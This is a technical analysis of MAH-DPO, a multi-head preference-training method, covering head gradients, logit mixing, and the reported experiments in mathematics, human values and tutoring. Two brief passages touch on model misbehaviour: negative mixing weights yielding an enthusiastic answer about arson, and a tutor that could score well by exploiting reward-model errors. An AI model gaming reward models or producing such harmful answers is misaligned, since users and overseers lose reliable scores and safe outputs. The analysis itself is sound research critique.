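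Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 both have a normalization layer that rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the output head. In the example, $u_1 - u_2$ points in the same direction as $h$, so the second step only makes $h$ longer, and the normalization layer would remove that effect. With one prompt and no noise, the earlier layers would therefore again receive no useful gradient.

In real training, the difference between the heads builds up over many prompts. Suppose a second prompt, with hidden state $h'$, has the same conflict, with helpfulness labels favoring A and honesty labels favoring B. Then $u_1 - u_2$ contains a multiple of $h + h'$, and the backbone can turn the two hidden states toward each other, even with normalization. If the second prompt's labels are reversed, the difference contains $h - h'$ and the backbone turns the hidden states apart. The backbone can thus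 learn to group prompts by the kind of conflict they pose.

With so few prompts and tokens, the example cannot reproduce the decline that Shen and colleagues saw in their single-head model on conflicting pairs.

Separate heads also have a drawback when the labels agree. A single head is trained on all the pairs, but an accuracy head is never updated directly on an engagement pair, even when both objectives favor the same response. Engagement pairs can affect the accuracy head only through changes to the shared backbone.

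### The settings for mathematics and human values

For the accuracy pairs, Shen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate up to 30 solutions to each of 12,000 training problems. They checked each final answer against the known one and paired the first correct solution with the first incorrect one. Fewer than half the problems produced a pair, probably because the model solved many of the others every time and some never.

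For engagement, they generated ten solutions per problem and used a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to separate clear, intuitive explanations from terse, mechanical ones. They told the model to ignore correctness, so a lively but wrong solution can be preferred in an engagement pair. This is one way the two mathematics objectives can conflict.

The human-values data consist of the helpfulness and honesty pairs from UltraFeedback plus 50,800 pairs for truthfulness. The table lists the training settings for both domains:

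| Setting | Mathematics | Human values |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Heads | 2 | 3 |
| Preference pairs | 13,504 | 167,300 |
| Learning rate, fine-tuning | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Passes over the data, fine-tuning | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate, MAH-DPO | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Passes over the data, MAH-DPO | 2 | 1 |
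| Pairs per batch, MAH-DPO | 128 | 120 |
| Maximum tokens, prompt | 512 | 256 |
| Maximum tokens, prompt and response | 1,536 | 768 |
| Scale of the initial noise | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The mathematics run used $\beta = 0.1$. Two passes over 13,504 pairs in batches of 128 take 211 training steps. One pass over the human-values pairs takes about 1,400 steps.

### How far a head can move

The backbone treats the objectives differently only to the extent that the heads differ, so it matters how far such short runs can move a head. The rough estimate that follows is not from Shen and colleagues, whose published settings omit the optimizer and the noise distribution. It assumes Adam (a very common optimizer for language models), a constant learning rate, and noise whose standard deviation equals the stated scale.

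Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, and a weight whose gradient changes sign moves less. In the mathematics run, 211 steps at $10^{-6}$ allow a total change of about 0.0002 per weight, or about half that if the learning rate fell steadily to zero. The initial noise, at 0.001, is about five times the most that training is likely to change a typical weight.

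The learned changes can still affect the logits more than noise does. Each column's gradient is a sum of multiples of hidden states, so the changes tend to have the same pattern of signs as the hidden states that produced them. When the head later multiplies the column by a similar $h$, the products mostly add up, whereas with noise about half are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel.

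For a hidden state of 3,584 numbers around 1 in size, the learned change to a single logit could reach

$$3{,}584 \times 0.00021 \approx 0.76$$

A logit shift of 0.76 is more than 12 times the shift of about 0.06 from the initial noise. If one token's logit rises by 0.76 and another's falls by the same amount, the odds between them change by a factor of about 4.5.

These figures are close to the maximum, because they assume that every step pushes the same token in the same direction in much the same context. If only a tenth of the learned change lined up with $h$, it would have about as large an effect as the noise. For human values, with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the figures are 2.9 for the learned change and 0.32 for the noise.

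Updates this small can also be lost to rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding $10^{-6}$ to a weight of that size and rounding the result leaves the weight unchanged. Training therefore has to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, as mixed-precision setups usually do.

If the optimizer is Adam, the training weights $\alpha_i$ have little effect on how far each head moves. Halving $\alpha_j$ halves every gradient that head $j$ receives, but Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which also halves, so the head moves almost as far as before. The weights still matter in the backbone, where the gradients from all objectives are added together and $\alpha_j$ sets objective $j$'s share of the sum. Adjusting the weights would therefore mostly change how much each objective shapes the hidden state.

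The same estimate suggests that the gradients in the backbone remain almost as opposed as they would be with a single head. If the original head's weights are around 0.02 in size, the columns for any two tokens differ by a vector of length about 1.7. Training can make this vector diverge between two heads by about 0.05, and the noise separates the two versions by about 0.12 from the start. When two objectives give opposite labels for the same choice of token, their gradients on $h$ would still cancel by more than 90%.

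Most of what remains would come from the noise. So although the noise has only a small effect on the logits, it may help the backbone begin to separate the objectives. It gives each head a different direction, mostly unrelated to $h$, along which the backbone can separate them, and the normalization layer would leave most of that direction intact.

When a preference appears in only one objective's data, the backbone update changes the relevant logits by almost the same amount in every head, because the heads are nearly identical. This helps when the objectives agree, as they mostly do on the human-values data. When they disagree, each head can correct the shared change only through its own small update. Heads trained this way would probably behave much alike, and in mathematics the accuracy and engagement heads did score within two percentage points of each other on both measures.

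## Mixing the heads when the model generates text

A program can generate text from a trained MAH-DPO model in two ways. It can choose one head, such as the honesty head, and ignore the rest, or it can mix the logits of several heads. Mixing uses weights $w_1$ to $w_H$, none of them negative, that sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{H} w_i z_i\Big)_v$$

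Choosing one head is the special case in which its weight is 1. Shen and colleagues call the mixture with equal weights the ensemble. Unlike the training weights $\alpha_i$, the mixing weights can change without retraining, even partway through an answer. Language models usually store intermediate results for the text so far to avoid reprocessing it for every new token. Here those results come from the backbone alone, so they remain valid when the mixing weights change.

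### Merging the heads into one

Every head is linear and receives the same hidden state, so the mixed logits are

$$\sum_i w_i z_i = \sum_i w_i W_i^\top h = \Big(\sum_i w_i W_i\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

The right-hand side is the output of a single head whose matrix is the weighted average of the other heads' matrices. Apart from rounding, a model with this merged head gives every token the same probability as the mixture does.

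Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out the same equivalence between mixing logits and averaging parameters for models that differ only in a final linear layer. The equivalence fails for models that differ throughout, because their hidden states differ. With three separate models and equal weights, they found that mixing logits gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters, but mixing requires running all three models for every token. With several heads on one backbone, developers can mix logits with no more computation than a merged model needs.

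A developer who has settled on fixed weights can therefore merge the heads once and serve an ordinary single-head model. This removes all the extra computation of mixing. Shen and colleagues measured a 13% increase in the average time per answer with two heads, from 9.26 to 10.46 seconds. Merging two heads of Qwen2.5-7B takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, while generating one token takes about 7 billion.

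Most of that increase probably comes from longer answers rather than from the extra head. Speed hardly changed, at 67.0 tokens per second with one head and 66.7 with two. If the times and speeds were measured in the same runs, the single-head model wrote about 620 tokens per answer and the two-head ensemble about 698. A merged head would write the same longer answers, so it would avoid the extra gigabyte of memory and the 0.45% loss of speed, but not the rest of the added time. It could save more time on a system whose speed depends mainly on reading weights from memory, since a second head adds almost 8% to the weights needed for each token.

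Separate heads remain useful when many users want different balances of the objectives. The program can compute every head's logits for a batch of users and then apply each user's weights. This avoids the repeated merging that Gupta and colleagues criticized in soups.

### A geometric mean of the heads

Each head's logits equal the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token. The softmax removes such constants, which leaves

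$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \pi_i(v)^{w_i}, \qquad Z = \sum_u \prod_i \pi_i(u)^{w_i}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the heads' probabilities, divided by $Z$ so that the results sum to 1. With equal weights and two heads, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its two probabilities. The table compares this with the ordinary, arithmetic mean:

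| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First head | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second head | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean, before division | 0.346 | 0.300 | 0.224 |
| Geometric mean, after division by 0.870 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both heads give token 2 a probability of 0.30, but the geometric mean raises it to 0.34 because it favors tokens that have similar probabilities under both heads. It also lets one head nearly rule out a token. If one head gives a token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.25, while the geometric mean before normalization is only 0.022. This is useful for an honesty head because a false statement to which it gives a very low probability stays unlikely even if the helpfulness head gives that statement a high probability.

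*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference between the two means in terms of KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. The geometric mean minimizes the weighted sum of divergences from the mixture to the heads, which is large when the mixture gives high probability to tokens that a head gives low probability. The arithmetic mean minimizes the weighted sum of divergences from the heads to the mixture, which is large when the mixture gives low probability to tokens that a head gives high probability.

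The choice of mean matters only where the heads differ considerably. With two possible tokens, if the heads give the first one probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55, both means come to 0.525. MAH-DPO heads are probably this close on most tokens, because training changes them so little.

### When the mixture is optimal

Suppose a user values each objective's reward $r_i$ by the weight $w_i$. The best policy under the usual penalty for drift is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the combined reward. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference model can be split among the factors:

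$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta} \;=\; \prod_i \Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}\Big)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i (\pi_i^*)^{w_i}$$

Each expression in parentheses is, up to a constant, the best policy $\pi_i^*$ for one reward alone. The geometric mean of these policies is therefore the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. Shi and colleagues base their method on this argument, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to policies that differ in a learned prefix.

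The result requires each part to be optimal for its own reward and all parts to share one reference model. If the parts were trained with different penalty strengths $\beta_i$, their mixture is still optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards, with each reward weighted in proportion to $w_i/\beta_i$.

The algebra also works with negative weights, as long as all the weights sum to 1. Shi and colleagues tried this with one model trained for better answers and one trained for safer answers. Raising the first weight from 1 to 5 and lowering the second from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88, and the mixture gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. Averaging the two models' parameters with the same weights produced only a repeated word. With linear heads, merging and mixing are the same, so a merged head would not break down in this way and could give the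 same harmful answers as the mixture. A service that lets users set the weights should therefore reject negative ones.

MAH-DPO meets the requirement that the heads share a reference model, but probably not the requirement that each head be optimal for its own objective. Each head could reach that optimum if the backbone were flexible enough and training ran to completion, because the total loss is a sum of separate losses. In practice, training runs are short, and each head learns partly from the others' objectives through the shared backbone.

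A simple model shows what this does to the user's control. Suppose the first of two heads is optimal for $r_1 + \varepsilon r_2$ instead of $r_1$, and the second for $r_2 + \varepsilon r_1$. Their mixture is then optimal for

$$(w_1 + \varepsilon w_2)\,r_1 + (w_2 + \varepsilon w_1)\,r_2$$

Moving all the weight from the first head to the second lowers the first objective's share from 100% to 0% when $\varepsilon = 0$, but only from 53% to 47% when $\varepsilon = 0.9$. The mixture is then still optimal for some balance of the two rewards, but not the one the user asked for, and the user can no longer reach most other balances.

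Shi and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward, after subtracting the penalty, a mixture can lose when its parts are imperfect. If no response's log-probability is off by more than $L$ in any part, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each part is at most $C$, the mixture loses at most $2e^{C}L$. With $L = 0.5$, the bound is 2.7 for $C = 1$ but 148 for $C = 5$. Both $L$ and $C$ apply to whole responses, so small errors at hundreds of tokens can add up, and the bound may be too loose to be useful for long answers.

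### Whole responses and single tokens

The optimal policy above is a distribution over whole responses, but a program mixes the heads one token at a time. This produces a different distribution because it divides by a new normalizing constant $Z$ at every step. $Z$ is 1 where the heads agree and smaller where they disagree. Dividing by it removes the reduction in probability that a whole-response mixture would apply to a response where the heads disagree.

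For example, suppose an answer can open with A or B, and both heads give each opening a probability of one half. After A, both heads continue in the same way. After B, there are two possible continuations, which one head gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Token-by-token mixing with equal weights chooses B half the time.

For whole responses, the geometric mean before normalization is 0.5 for the answer that begins with A and $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05} = 0.15$ for each of the two answers that begin with B. Dividing by the total of 0.8 gives A a probability of 62.5% and B 37.5%. The optimal policy favors A because each continuation of B is bad for one of the objectives, but neither head's first-token probabilities reflect this.

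Robotics researchers studied the same problem with Q-functions, which score an action by the expected reward after taking it. For an optimal head, the logits are these scores divided by $\beta$ and shifted by a constant. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves that the average of two optimal Q-functions is never lower than the true Q-function for the averaged reward. The average can be too high, by an amount that depends on how far the two policies diverge later.

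*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the exact correction for any pair of weights. In the example, the correction lowers the logit of B by $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, which reduces B's probability from 50% to 37.5%. For real text, computing the correction would require knowing how much the heads differ in every possible continuation.

Chan and colleagues show that mixing token by token and mixing whole completions can give very different results. They gave the small language model GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find names that fit both. Mixing token by token favored bland completions such as "a great guy", which begin with words that are likely under either prompt. Mixing whole completions favored "Carl Sagan". They also scored the same 200 completions under a single prompt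 that asked for a physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-completion mixture and 0.090 with the token-by-token mixture.

Their remedy is to generate several partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying those that score higher under the whole-response mixture and dropping others. Ten partial responses require about ten times as much generation. MAH-DPO's heads share a backbone, and their outputs differ much less than GPT-2's answers to two prompts, so the error at each token is probably small, although it can build up over a long answer.

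Mixing can also work well without any correction. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one robot policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy alone succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the combined policy succeeded in all ten.

### Changing the weights in mathematics

Shen and colleagues varied the weights of the two heads in mathematics and averaged three runs at each setting. The table gives the results with their standard deviations:

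| Weight on accuracy head | Weight on engagement head | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.735 ± 0.007 | 0.867 ± 0.009 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.735 ± 0.015 | 0.864 ± 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 ± 0.012 | 0.873 ± 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.719 ± 0.018 | 0.877 ± 0.011 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.727 ± 0.008 | 0.884 ± 0.006 |

Changing the weights moves average accuracy and engagement in roughly the expected direction, but not far. The researchers conclude that the weights give smooth control over a trade-off between the two, but accuracy stays between 0.719 and 0.735, a range of eight problems in a test of 500, and engagement stays between 0.864 and 0.884. Training raised engagement by at least 36 percentage points from the original model's 0.501, while the choice of weights changed it by at most two.

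Some of the differences may be due to chance. Across three runs, the engagement head leads the accuracy head in engagement by almost three standard errors, but the accuracy head leads in accuracy by only 1.4 standard errors. If the runs differ only in the random sampling of answers, these standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

By average score, none of the three mixtures is on the Pareto front. The accuracy head alone scores higher on both objectives than the mixture with a weight of 0.75 on accuracy, and the engagement head alone scores higher on both than the other two mixtures. The gaps are small enough to be noise, but the results give a developer no reason to prefer a mixture to a single head for mathematics. The simple model above predicts this narrow range of scores when each head has largely learned the other's objective.

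### Mixtures that beat every head

The results for human values look quite different:

| Weights (helpful, honest, truthful) | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.631 ± 0.005 | 0.347 ± 0.007 | 0.224 ± 0.010 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.626 ± 0.005 | 0.352 ± 0.008 | 0.230 ± 0.005 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.626 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.003 | 0.229 ± 0.006 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.641 ± 0.008 | 0.369 ± 0.007 | 0.246 ± 0.009 |
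| ½, 0, ½ | 0.637 ± 0.002 | 0.365 ± 0.009 | 0.243 ± 0.002 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 0.633 ± 0.007 | 0.365 ± 0.006 | 0.242 ± 0.001 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.639 ± 0.004 | 0.369 ± 0.004 | 0.248 ± 0.007 |

All four mixtures score higher on every objective than any of the three heads alone. Even the mixture of the helpfulness and honesty heads scores higher on truthfulness than the truthfulness head does. On average, mixing adds 0.010 to helpfulness, 0.019 to honesty and 0.017 to truthfulness. The heads differ by only 0.005 to 0.006 on each objective, so whether the program mixes heads matters more than which ones it mixes.

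This result is strange if mixing is meant to trade one objective for another, because a compromise should fall between the specialists. Shen and colleagues infer that the heads' signals reinforce each other. That is possible, but the random noise added to each head before training could be a more mundane explanation.

Training for human values could move a weight by at most about a seventh of the noise's scale, so most of the noise remained after training. By the earlier estimate, that noise arbitrarily changes a token's odds by almost 40%. Averaging two heads with independent noise halves the noise's variance, and averaging three reduces it by two thirds. A mixture could therefore beat every individual head simply because it is less noisy.

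Two patterns fit this explanation. In mathematics, where the noise was five times smaller, mixing brought no gain. For human values, if the harm is proportional to the variance of the noise, mixing three heads should bring a third more gain than mixing two. It brought 14% to 28% more, depending on the objective, although differences this small could be chance.

A further result counts against noise as the whole explanation. Shen and colleagues also trained a model on 7,500 pairs for which helpfulness and honesty disagree:

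| Trained on conflicting pairs | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness head | 0.620 ± 0.003 | 0.350 ± 0.004 |
| Honesty head | 0.605 ± 0.007 | 0.360 ± 0.004 |
| Equal mixture | 0.612 ± 0.010 | 0.353 ± 0.010 |

Here, the mixture scores almost exactly halfway between the heads on helpfulness and slightly below halfway on honesty. If this model started with the same amount of noise, averaging should have helped it too.

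The conflict result fits better with the idea that mixing the heads combines what they learned from different labels. Scores on the three human values tend to rise and fall together, so an honesty label often carries information about helpfulness too. Each head learns its own objective imperfectly, and averaging can cancel some of the errors. When the labels conflict, the heads have little common information to combine, and the mixture becomes a compromise between the objectives.

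The geometric mean might also improve accuracy. Chan and colleagues point out that if one model is picked at random for each response, the expected accuracy is the weighted average of the models' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best model's. A geometric mean can exceed it. When they combined one model's answers to two different prompts, mixtures that favor agreement beat the better prompt alone on most tasks, but not on multiple-choice questions. This benefit requires components that make different mistakes, and these heads may be too similar.

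Answer length may also be a factor. The human-values answers were scored by trained reward models, which often favor longer ones. The timing figures suggest that the mathematics ensemble wrote longer answers than a single-head model, so the human-values mixtures may also have written longer answers than their individual heads did.

The most direct test would be to retrain the human-values model without noise and repeat the comparison. If the single heads improved to match the mixtures, noise was the cause, and developers should use less of it or merge the heads after training. If the mixtures still did better, the gain would have to come from the labels or from the way the heads combine. Another test would be to train three heads on the same helpfulness pairs, each with different noise. A mixture of those heads could gain from averaging, but not from pooling different objectives.

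## What the experiments with several output heads found

Shen and colleagues tested MAH-DPO on mathematics, human values and tutoring. They compared it with ordinary DPO on pooled pairs, with MODPO and with soups, and averaged three runs for each score.

### The tasks and the judges

The mathematics test used 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A program checked the final answers for accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which had also labeled the engagement pairs for training, judged whether each solution was engaging. For human values, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback pairs and used them to score helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. They set aside 2,000 examples per objective for testing.

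The tutoring data are 1,362 dialogues between real students and Socratic Mind, an AI tutor that teaches Python by asking questions. The dialogues average eight turns. In one, the tutor shows a short program that tells a child to go to bed or finish homework. The student explains the program, and the tutor then asks the student to change it to print "Almost done" when exactly 30 minutes are left.

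To make preference pairs, the researchers cut 1,000 dialogues off partway and had a model write five tutor replies for each. Reward models scored the replies for accuracy (being correct and setting a task with a checkable answer) and engagement (giving the student a specific programming step to do right away). The best and worst replies on each objective became a pair. In the test, a language model played the student and answered the trained tutor, and reward models scored the exchange.

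### Comparison with other training methods

The table gives the main results. The MAH-DPO row shows results for the equal mixture of all heads, and the soup merges DPO models trained separately for each objective.

| Method | Math: accuracy | Math: engagement | Helpful | Honest | Truthful | Tutoring: accuracy | Tutoring: engagement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.711 | 0.501 | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.656 | 0.322 |
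| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.730 | 0.592 | 0.555 | 0.300 | 0.199 | 0.679 | 0.347 |
| Single-head DPO | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 0.704 | 0.446 |
| MODPO | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.705 | 0.360 |
| Soup | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | – | – |
| MAH-DPO | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 0.689 | 0.451 |

MAH-DPO did best on human values, where the mixture of heads led on all three objectives by more than the variation between runs. Each head on its own beat MODPO on helpfulness, but only the honesty head beat it on honesty, by 0.004, and none beat it on truthfulness. Most of the lead over MODPO therefore appeared only after mixing.

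In mathematics, preference training hardly affected accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 0.730, and every later method in the table scored within three problems out of 500 of that result. The methods differed mainly in engagement, where MAH-DPO scored almost 14 points higher than MODPO.

On tutoring, MAH-DPO brought no clear gain. Its accuracy was 0.689, compared with 0.705 for MODPO. It had the highest engagement score, but single-head DPO was only 0.005 behind, less than half a standard deviation, and was more accurate by almost three standard errors. Shen and colleagues describe the result as a shift toward engagement that keeps accuracy usable. That fairly describes the comparison with MODPO, but single-head DPO was about as engaging without losing accuracy.

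The researchers also used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a model on the equally weighted sum of the three normalized reward scores for human values. Helpfulness rose to 0.676, higher than any method in the table, but honesty fell to 0.292 and truthfulness to 0.146, both below the base model's scores.

Shen and colleagues take this as support for keeping the objectives separate. But the three scores add up to 1.11 for PPO and 1.20 for MODPO, so PPO did worse on roughly the quantity it was supposed to maximize. Normalization may have given helpfulness too much influence, or the training may have needed better tuning, so this single PPO baseline is weak evidence against combining rewards in general.

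### How reliable the scores are

The engagement judge in mathematics checks solutions for intuitive explanations, relatable examples and clear language. When Shen and colleagues calibrated it on 200 human-labeled solutions, its judgments matched 75.8% of the labels.

They later asked three annotators to label solutions to 100 problems from the base model and from MAH-DPO. By majority vote, 64% of the base model's solutions and 87% of MAH-DPO's were engaging. The Qwen judge rated 46% and 85% as engaging, a gain of 39 points compared with the annotators' 23. All three annotators rated MAH-DPO higher, but their standards differed widely, with the share of base model solutions they called engaging ranging from 39% to 80%.

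The judge agreed with the majority vote on 77% of the solutions. They would agree on about 58% by chance, given how many solutions each called engaging. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

GPT-4o, which is from a different model family than the original judge, rated 84.2% of base solutions and 96.8% of MAH-DPO solutions as engaging. Shen and colleagues write that this matches the original judge in direction and scale, but the gain of 12.6 points is only about a third of the 37 points in the main results. GPT-4o is a more lenient judge, which left less room for improvement. The relative drops in the share of unengaging solutions are closer, at 80% for GPT-4o, 75% for the Qwen judge and 64% for the human majority.

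MAH-DPO seems to make solutions more engaging than the base model's. But these checks did not include single-head DPO, MODPO or soups, so the evidence for its lead over those methods comes only from the Qwen judge.

The evidence is weaker for the other two tasks, where nobody checked the final scores by hand. The reward models for human values were trained on the same dataset as the models they score, and a language model produced the ratings in that dataset. A high score therefore means agreement with those ratings, which may differ from readers' preferences.

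In tutoring, the engagement score measures students' opinions only indirectly. Students rated how much the sessions had helped their understanding, and GPT-4o's judgments matched 66% of these ratings on 80 test samples. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels matched 81% of those labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model would match the students' ratings only about 60% of the time. Similar reward models also chose the training pairs, so a tutor could score well by learning their mistakes.

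*PEARL* (2026), which trains a tutoring model with reinforcement learning, has a stronger test, in which experienced teachers compared complete dialogues in random order without knowing which model had produced them. The teachers preferred the trained tutor to its base model and to two other tutoring systems in 66% to 83% of comparisons.

### Guiding generation with reward models

MAHALO, the framework around MAH-DPO, also uses step-level reward models to choose among candidate next steps while the model writes. To train the one for mathematical accuracy, Shen and colleagues had a model finish each partial solution five times. They scored the latest step with an existing reward model and added a bonus for each completion that reached the right answer. They multiplied the bonus by 0.9 for every remaining step, so a correct answer four steps later adds $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The new model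 learned to predict the average over the five completions, so its score reflects both whether a step looks right and whether it tends to lead to a correct answer.

The base model's accuracy was 0.685 when generating step by step, and guidance from this reward model raised it to 0.799. The MAH-DPO mixture reached 0.800 with guidance, which is almost no improvement in accuracy, but its solutions were much more engaging (0.855 compared with 0.455).

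Shen and colleagues also tested unreliable guidance by picking a candidate at random half the time. In one setup, accuracy fell from 0.763 to 0.725, which they describe as keeping 94.9% of the clean score. But the base model reaches 90% of the clean score without any guidance, so the gain from guidance fell by half, as expected when half the choices are random.

The highest engagement score in mathematics, 0.906, comes from combining MAH-DPO with engagement guidance and a special prompt. The prompt calls for intuitive explanations, relatable examples and clear language, which are almost exactly the judge's criteria. With the normal prompt, the same combination scored 0.681. The base model scored 0.903 with the special prompt and guidance, so MAH-DPO contributed very little to the highest score.

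The 0.681 is also strange, because the MAH-DPO mixture scored 0.873 without guidance. Guidance toward engagement apparently made it less engaging by 19 points, though it increased engagement in every other comparison. The 0.873 may have come from a run with the special prompt, which by itself raised the base model from 0.513 to 0.701. In that case, part of MAH-DPO's large lead over the other training methods would be due to the prompt. The published results are not enough to confirm this, but the code is public, so another group could run every method with both prompts.

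The combined results for tutoring are also inconsistent. In the main table, MAH-DPO's accuracy is 0.716 with accuracy guidance and 0.712 with engagement guidance. In the appendix, the same combinations score 0.666 and 0.651. MAH-DPO scored 0.689 without guidance, so guidance improves accuracy in the main table but lowers it in the appendix. Engagement guidance increases engagement in both tables, to 0.542 and 0.515 respectively.

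### How much the heads specialize

Shen and colleagues write that the specialized heads reliably lead on their own objectives. They do on six of the seven objectives, but the honesty head scores higher on truthfulness. If the heads were interchangeable and the seven comparisons independent, a result this good would occur about 3% of the time, so the heads have probably specialized a little.

The differences are small, however, and most are about the size of the standard deviations. The table shows, in hundredths, how much better an objective's own head does than the best of the other heads. It also gives the same difference for guided generation, where reward models guide the base model toward each objective, because this shows how far apart the objectives can be.

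| Objective | Between heads | Between guided runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Math: accuracy | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| Math: engagement | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Truthfulness | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Tutoring: accuracy | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Tutoring: engagement | 0.3 | 20.0 |

The guided figures for human values and tutoring are probably too high, because the same reward models choose and score the text. The mathematical accuracy figures do not have this problem, because a program checks the answers, and there the gap is still seven times as large as the gap between heads.

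Heads can also end up alike because the objectives hardly differ. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a pair of objectives with so little conflict that even training a separate model for each balance of the two produced only slightly different results. This may partly explain why heads are similar for human values, where the scores are strongly correlated. It does not explain the similarity for mathematics or tutoring, where guidance toward one objective or the other leads to very different results.

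Short training is a more likely cause, especially for tutoring. Two passes over 2,000 pairs in batches of 256 take only 16 steps. By the estimate used for the mathematics run, a head's weights could move by at most 0.000016 and a logit by about 0.06, which is no more than the initial noise. The mixture's engagement score still rose from 0.347 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.451, so nearly all of this improvement must have come from the backbone.

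That makes the results for human values harder to explain. If the heads remain nearly identical, the backbone should receive much the same updates as in a single-head model. Yet the MAH-DPO mixture beats single-head DPO by 0.035 on helpfulness and 0.063 on honesty. A fairer baseline would be one head trained with the same batches and the same weight for each objective. If that baseline did as well as MAH-DPO, the gain would come from balancing the data, and the extra heads would be unnecessary.

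Shen and colleagues left out two other controls. They did not test heads that start without noise, nor did they train heads on a frozen backbone, which would show what the heads can achieve by themselves. They also did not measure how often the objectives' gradients conflict in the backbone, so the claim that MAH-DPO reduces interference there is based on the final scores.

### Training only on pairs that conflict

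The strongest evidence for separating the objectives comes from a test with 7,500 pairs, each containing a more helpful response and a more honest one. In some pairs the more helpful response is labeled as preferred, and in the others the more honest one is. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) defines the conflict rate of a dataset as the fraction of jointly labeled pairs in which the preferred response differs between two objectives. The conflict rate in this test is 100%.

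| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.300 |
| Single-head DPO | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Soup | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, equal mixture | 0.612 | 0.353 |

The base and fine-tuned models have the same scores as in the main comparison, so the test prompts were evidently the same and only the training pairs changed.

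Single-head DPO collapsed, while the other methods improved on both objectives. Shen and colleagues attribute the collapse to contradictory signals passing through one output head. But MODPO, which also has one head, did not collapse. It avoids the contradiction by training on only one objective's pairs. The soup, which trains on each objective's pairs separately, came within 0.005 of the MAH-DPO mixture on both scores. The test is good evidence for keeping conflicting labels apart, but it does not show that output heads do this better than other methods.

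Contradictory labels alone do not explain such a severe collapse either. Opposite labels on the same two responses should cancel and leave the model near its starting honesty score of about 0.300, but honesty fell by three quarters. Helpfulness also fell, so training did not simply favor one objective over the other. The model's answers probably became worse in general.

One possible cause is a known weakness of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. This happened even when training used a single prompt with one-token responses. When the two responses were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of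 the preferred response. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply reduced the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses, including on test data.

Pairs of competent answers that differ only in how cautious they are could be especially prone to displacement. But the MAH-DPO heads and the models in the soup also trained with DPO on conflicting pairs, and they did not collapse. Displacement could therefore explain the collapse only if it is much worse when the labels are mixed. This could happen if the opposing labels keep the loss high, because the factor $c_i$ then stays near its starting value and the updates remain strong. When the labels are consistent, the loss falls and the updates shrink.

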